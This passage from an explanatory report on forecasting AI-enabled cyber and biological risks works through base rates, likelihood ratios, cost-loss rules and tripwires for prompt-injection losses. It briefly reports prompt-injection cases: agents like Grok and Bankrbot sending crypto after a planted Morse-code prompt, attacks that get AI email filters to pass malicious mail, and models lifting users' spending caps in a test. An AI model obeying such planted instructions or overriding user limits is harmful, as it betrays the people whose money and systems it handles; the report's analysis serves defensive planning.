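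If two providers' lists of 100 indicators shared four, capture-recapture would put the total at 2,500, so each provider would be seeing about 4% of the activity. That figure is probably too low, because providers have different customers and specialize in different regions, which reduces overlap even when each covers its own area well. Still, a forecaster shouldn't grade a warning as wrong because one company saw nothing, and shouldn't treat two companies' reports as confirming each other until someone has checked that they describe the same attackers.

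### When a warning prevents the attack

If companies take a warning seriously and fix the problem, the attack may never come, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Israel's spring mobilization may have discouraged an attack in this way, or Egypt may not have been ready to launch one. This is a sound objection to counting every unfulfilled warning as a mistake, but people can also use it to excuse any warning that didn't come true.

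A year without an attack after strong precautions is weak evidence about whether the threat was real. Suppose a forecaster thinks a threat is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that a real one would have a 70% chance of causing an attack within a year without precautions. If no precautions are taken and no attack occurs that year, the probability that the threat was real falls from 50% to 23%. If precautions that would stop four in five attacks were in place, it falls only to 46%.

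Other evidence can separate the two explanations, because prevented attacks usually leave traces. For the May 2026 zero-day, Google had the exploit and worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw, so the threat was real, whoever deserves credit for stopping it. Unit 42's data on AI malware suggests that defenses were not holding back a wave of attacks during the period it covers. If they had been, the records should show blocked attempts with a wide range of samples. Unit 42's products blocked every sample that reached a customer, but 393 of the 405 samples never appeared in the records.

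It also helps to compare those who acted on a warning with those who ignored it, even if the comparison doesn't settle whether the warning was right. Governments and companies spent heavily before 2000 to fix computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong. Critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries used software that others had already repaired.

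Evidence from the 2024 elections favors the false-alarm explanation, at least for images. From August 2024 the chatbot Grok made images of the American candidates with few restrictions, and there was no clear sign of the predicted disruption. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for such images in the month before the vote. Those refusals might have prevented many deepfakes, but many of the requests were surely jokes.

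The NCSC could run a better comparison than any of these. Its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organizations in a year to signs that someone might have broken into their systems. The agency could compare organizations that acted quickly with similar ones that did nothing. They would need to be similar because organizations that respond quickly tend to have better security anyway. If those that acted quickly suffered much less harm, the alerts probably prevented some of it. The agency could instead delay the alerts to a randomly chosen group by a few days, but that would be hard to justify if the danger was serious.

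Forecasters can avoid much of the argument by stating in advance how the risk depends on the response. The NCSC's 2025 assessment partly does this. It gives a "realistic possibility", or 40 to 50%, that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses lag or stay the same, but it gives no probability for the case where defenses improve. A complete forecast might put the chance of a certain attack at 40% if companies install fixes as slowly as they do today and at 15% if most install them within a week. Whoever scores the forecast would then check how fast companies installed the fixes and use the matching number.

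## Turning the evidence into a forecast and a decision

A company whose AI agents can spend money needs to estimate how likely indirect prompt injection is to cause large, independently confirmed financial losses by the end of 2027. It can then decide how much to spend on defence. The example below uses real sightings, but the starting probability and likelihood ratios are illustrative.

### Writing the question

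RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful model for a scorable forecasting question. A "yes" required substantial use of AI, attribution to a state group, and measurable disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country, such as a two-hour outage or a loss above $1 million. Blocked attacks and pure spying did not count. The AI requirement was the weak point, because a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough to meet it.

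A question about prompt injection needs a stricter test of cause:

*By 31 December 2027, will a single campaign of indirect prompt injection have caused a net loss of at least $1 million?*

It also needs rules for deciding the answer:

- An AI system must have sent the money, or given away what the thief needed to take it, because it obeyed instructions planted in content it was reading for someone else.
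- The loss is the market value at the time of the theft, minus anything the thief returns within 90 days.
- The victim, a court, a regulator or the police must confirm the loss. An investigator who has seen the system's logs, and who doesn't work for the company that first reported the case, must confirm the cause.
- Confirmation can arrive until 30 June 2028, since reports often lag behind attacks.
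- If investigators still disagree about the cause on that date, or about whether the theft was genuine, the case does not count.

Several recent cases would be hard to classify without these rules. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker sent a prompt in Morse code on X to two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, which then transferred cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reported that, according to a developer, 80% of the money had been returned. That leaves a net loss of $30,000 to $40,000, far below the threshold. The attacker also addressed the agents directly, so this was arguably not indirect prompt injection.

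The causes of other cases are disputed. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post on a site for software developers, argues that a theft from an agent called AIXBT was not prompt injection in any meaningful sense, because the thief had a valid login. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes an agent that gave away $441,000 in tokens after someone tricked it on social media, but the episode may have been staged to promote the token.

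A warning from India's computer emergency team in November 2026 falls outside the question for a different reason. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers abused trusted business workflows. AI helped the attackers, but that doesn't mean anyone tricked an AI system into paying. These losses would count only if investigators traced them to planted instructions.

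### From 20% to 43%

Suppose the comparison class has 20 techniques that someone had already tried on a real target, and 4 of them caused a loss of this size within about 13 months, the time left until the end of 2027. The starting probability is then 20%, or odds of 0.25. This is higher than the 10% in the earlier example about attack waves because a single costly campaign is easier to achieve than a sustained rise among many attackers.

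Two pieces of evidence then raise the odds:

- Criminals are building prompt-injection tools for sale. This gets a likelihood ratio of 2.
- Unrelated observers have seen attempts to profit from prompt injection. This gets a ratio of 1.5.

0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

The ratio for the tools is far below the 120 for criminal exploit kits because Proofpoint found sellers but little sign of regular use. The sightings get a modest ratio because they overlap, since Unit 42 and Zscaler both found a site run by the same operator. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something the other does not. If the phishing emails Barracuda reported were made with one of the advertised tools, the combined ratio should be less than 3.

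Other evidence would lower the forecast. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the prompt injection their email security company had seen in the wild tried to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as safe. Those attackers were still trying to deceive people rather than rob agents. A forecaster might assign a ratio of 0.7 to this evidence and 1.5 to the Grok theft, which showed that text alone can empty an agent's wallet. The two would nearly cancel, leaving the forecast at 44%.

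Laboratory results should barely change the forecast. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models in a test by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps. This is alarming for anyone who relies on such caps, but forecasters already knew that agents could be tricked.

The starting value has a larger effect than any of these adjustments:

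| Starting probability | After both pieces of evidence | If one report is counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 72% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% |

With only 20 techniques in the comparison class, the 95% interval for the starting probability runs from 6% to 44%. The final forecast could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 70%, even if both likelihood ratios were exactly right. Publishing the 43% with that range would be more honest than publishing it alone.

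### Counting one report twice

The last column of the table shows how easy it is to count one discovery several times. Proofpoint's discovery of the tools was reported at least five times. Proofpoint published its own report, and Cybersecurity Dive and Underhill also covered the discovery. Tarre's (2026) article, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, ran under the same headline on the news site SecurityBrief UK and on IT Brief New Zealand.

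News sites would have covered Proofpoint's published findings whether or not a large theft was coming, so a repeated report has a likelihood ratio close to one. A forecaster who treats one repeat as new evidence, with a ratio of 2, ends up at 60% instead of 43%. Treating all five publications as separate discoveries would give 92%.

To avoid this, a forecaster can record who made each observation, when, and from what data, and apply one ratio to each observation. A later article needs its own ratio only if the reporter found something new, such as a customer who had used the tools or a victim who had lost money. Identical details, such as a price of $150 a month, are a good sign that two articles share a source.

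### What public forecasts and panels expect

The public forecasts here offer a rough check on the 43%, though none concerns prompt injection. In May 2023, two users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, opened the question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), about whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. In the companion question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* (dschwarz and will_aldred), the median forecast for a theft by AI cyberattack before 2025 was 5%.

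Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* copied another Metaculus question with the same deadline. Any one of a death, $10 million in damage or the shutdown of a large company would have been enough for a yes, but the question resolved no. RAND's question also resolved no on 1 July 2026, after 67 forecasters had put the chance of a yes at 4%.

These forecasts are far below 43%, partly because the events were harder to bring about. The $1 billion disaster threshold is a thousand times the one used here, and RAND's question required a state attacker and covered only about six months. Even so, the repeated negative answers are a reason to consider a starting value below 20%.

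Forecasts over longer periods give higher probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of such an event by 2031 of about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

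The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025:

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Even with rapid progress, the experts expected losses to grow by about 22% a year, more slowly than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The total also covers all cyber-enabled crime, so a rise in line with the forecast would be weak evidence about prompt injection.

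Experts seem to disagree most about scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that experts' estimates of AI's effect on the number of attackers or the damage varied much more than their estimates of its effect on probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year. That may be true if any use of AI counts, but the figure doesn't show how much of the damage AI caused.

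### When a defence is worth buying

A defence is worth buying when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

probability × share of loss prevented × loss > cost

If a defence costs $200,000 and prevents half of a $2 million loss, the threshold probability is 200,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000), or 20%. A company that would go bankrupt from a $2 million loss should act at a lower probability, because the rule gives one $2 million loss the same weight as a hundred losses of $20,000.

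The probability in this rule is the company's own chance of a loss, whereas the 43% is the chance that anyone loses at least $1 million. The two are close only for a company that a large theft would almost certainly affect, such as one that runs shopping agents for most of the market and refunds its customers. If that company would lose $2 million, it should buy the defence. The decision depends less on the starting probability than the forecast does, since any starting probability above about 8% would lead to the same choice.

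Suppose that if a large theft happened somewhere, 2% of the companies whose agents can make payments would each have lost $2 million. An ordinary company's chance of a loss is then 0.43 × 2%, or 0.86%. The defence would prevent an expected loss of only $8,600, so it isn't worth $200,000 to this company.

A limit on what an agent can spend in a day might cost $2,000 to set up and also prevent half the loss. Its threshold is 0.2%, so the ordinary company should adopt it even if the worldwide forecast were only slightly above 10%. The company can remove the limit the next day if it proves a nuisance. Cheap, reversible steps like this can make sense long before a wave is likely. The $2,000 must include the cost of delayed purchases. The bank or payment system should enforce the limit, since the models in the Cornell Tech and Yale test lifted caps that users had set.

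Cheap steps also weaken the case for expensive ones. Once the spending limit has halved the shopping-agent company's possible loss to $1 million, the $200,000 defence is worth buying only if the forecast probability is above 40%, a higher threshold than before. A forecast of 43% only just justifies it, and double-counting evidence could change the decision. A forecaster who started at 15% would reach 35%, which is too low to justify the defence. Counting one report twice would raise that to 51%, and the company would buy a defence the evidence didn't justify.

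Better data would help, but companies often lack good data on how frequently a particular kind of loss occurs, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026). The paper's model ranked machines well by risk of a security incident, but it drew on records from 110,924 machines at 23 organizations. Few companies could have a comparable record of thefts through AI agents.

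### Setting tripwires

A tripwire is an observation that a forecaster has agreed in advance will change the forecast and lead to a particular action. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news or to overreact to a dramatic headline. Starting from 43%, the shopping-agent company might use these:

| Observation | Who would see it | New forecast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
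| A confirmed theft of $100,000 or more through indirect prompt injection | Agent developers, payment companies | 69% | Require a person's approval for every new payee |
| Two unrelated criminals use the same purchased tool against agents | Email security companies | 60% | Stop agents from paying on the strength of an email |
| The number of agents that can pay without approval doubles in six months | Banks | 53% | Lower the spending limits |
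| The same web scan finds fewer malicious pages two quarters in a row | Researchers who repeat the scan | 38% | Postpone the $200,000 purchase |
| Sellers withdraw their tools because buyers say they don't work | Threat intelligence companies | 27% | Relax limits that customers dislike |

The new forecasts use illustrative likelihood ratios of 3, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. One employee should check every month for the observations these ratios apply to, and should have the authority to act on them. If the same event triggers two tripwires, only one ratio should apply.

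Some of this information is already obtainable. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents in customers' accounts, so banks may be able to count them. On 26 October 2026 Sublime Security, the company where Scholten and Filar work, published a report on an invoice fraud campaign that used prompt injection against email agents. That would have set off a tripwire for any attempt to defraud such agents, though the forecaster would first have to check whether it was the same campaign Barracuda described that month.

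Forecasters need to measure any decline actively, because reports can also become rarer when researchers move on to another subject. About half the forecast period will have passed by mid-June 2027. If no large loss has occurred by then and there is no other news, the forecast should fall to about 25%. It should fall a little less if confirmation usually takes months.

### When the first success could be catastrophic

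Waiting for early attacks is unacceptable when the first successful one could kill 100,000 people, as a biological attack might. A record without attacks is also poor evidence of safety. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one would be 97%. At an annual chance of 1.5%, it would still be 86%, so ten years without one would hardly help a government tell which risk it faced.

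The alternative is to act on capability tests, which measure what an AI system can do, or help people do, before anyone uses it in an attack. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters how test results would change their estimates of epidemic risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

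Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, so a government that relied on their timeline would have prepared too late.

Capability tests are most useful when lack of ability is what holds attackers back. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that this applies to worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. In April 2017 a group leaked powerful exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which together caused about $11 billion in damage by the paper's estimate. This suggests that some attackers were already willing to release such worms and lacked only the exploits.

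Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 people per round between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked how likely a worm would be to cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 if freely available AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write exploits for such a worm. The median expert's estimate rose from about 12% to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose from 5% to 15%.

The historical record can't show which group is closer to the truth. The report puts the base rate at about 13% a year, based on two worms since 2009 that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. Two cases are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 35% a year, and these two came from the same leak. Raising the threshold to $10 billion would halve the estimated rate, because only NotPetya caused that much damage.

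The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, and they could not rule out that a model like Anthropic's Mythos would qualify if somebody released it openly without safeguards. The simulations in which the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 did not test this ability, but they are a good reason to test it now.

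Acting on capability tests risks false alarms, because different tests can give very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

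The models could still have more than doubled novices' chances of success in the laboratory, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But a company that relied on the computer-based tasks alone would probably have overestimated how much its model helped in the laboratory.

Forecasters made the same mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with language models was 27%. Superforecasters were closest at 16%, and virologists were furthest off at 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of those without.

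The cost-loss rule shows how many false alarms might be tolerable. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If an epidemic cost $1 trillion, this reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year, so measures costing $500 million a year would pay for themselves even if 15 alarms in 16 were false.

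That conclusion depends heavily on the experts' estimate of how well the measures work. If the measures reduced the risk by only a tenth as much, an alarm would need a 59% chance of being real to justify the same spending. False alarms also do harm beyond wasted spending, since safeguards can block legitimate researchers.

A two-stage rule would reduce these drawbacks. A worrying result on a quick computer-based test would trigger temporary safeguards, and the results of a laboratory trial would then inform the decision about whether to keep them. The developer would have to hold back the model's weights until the trial was over, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.
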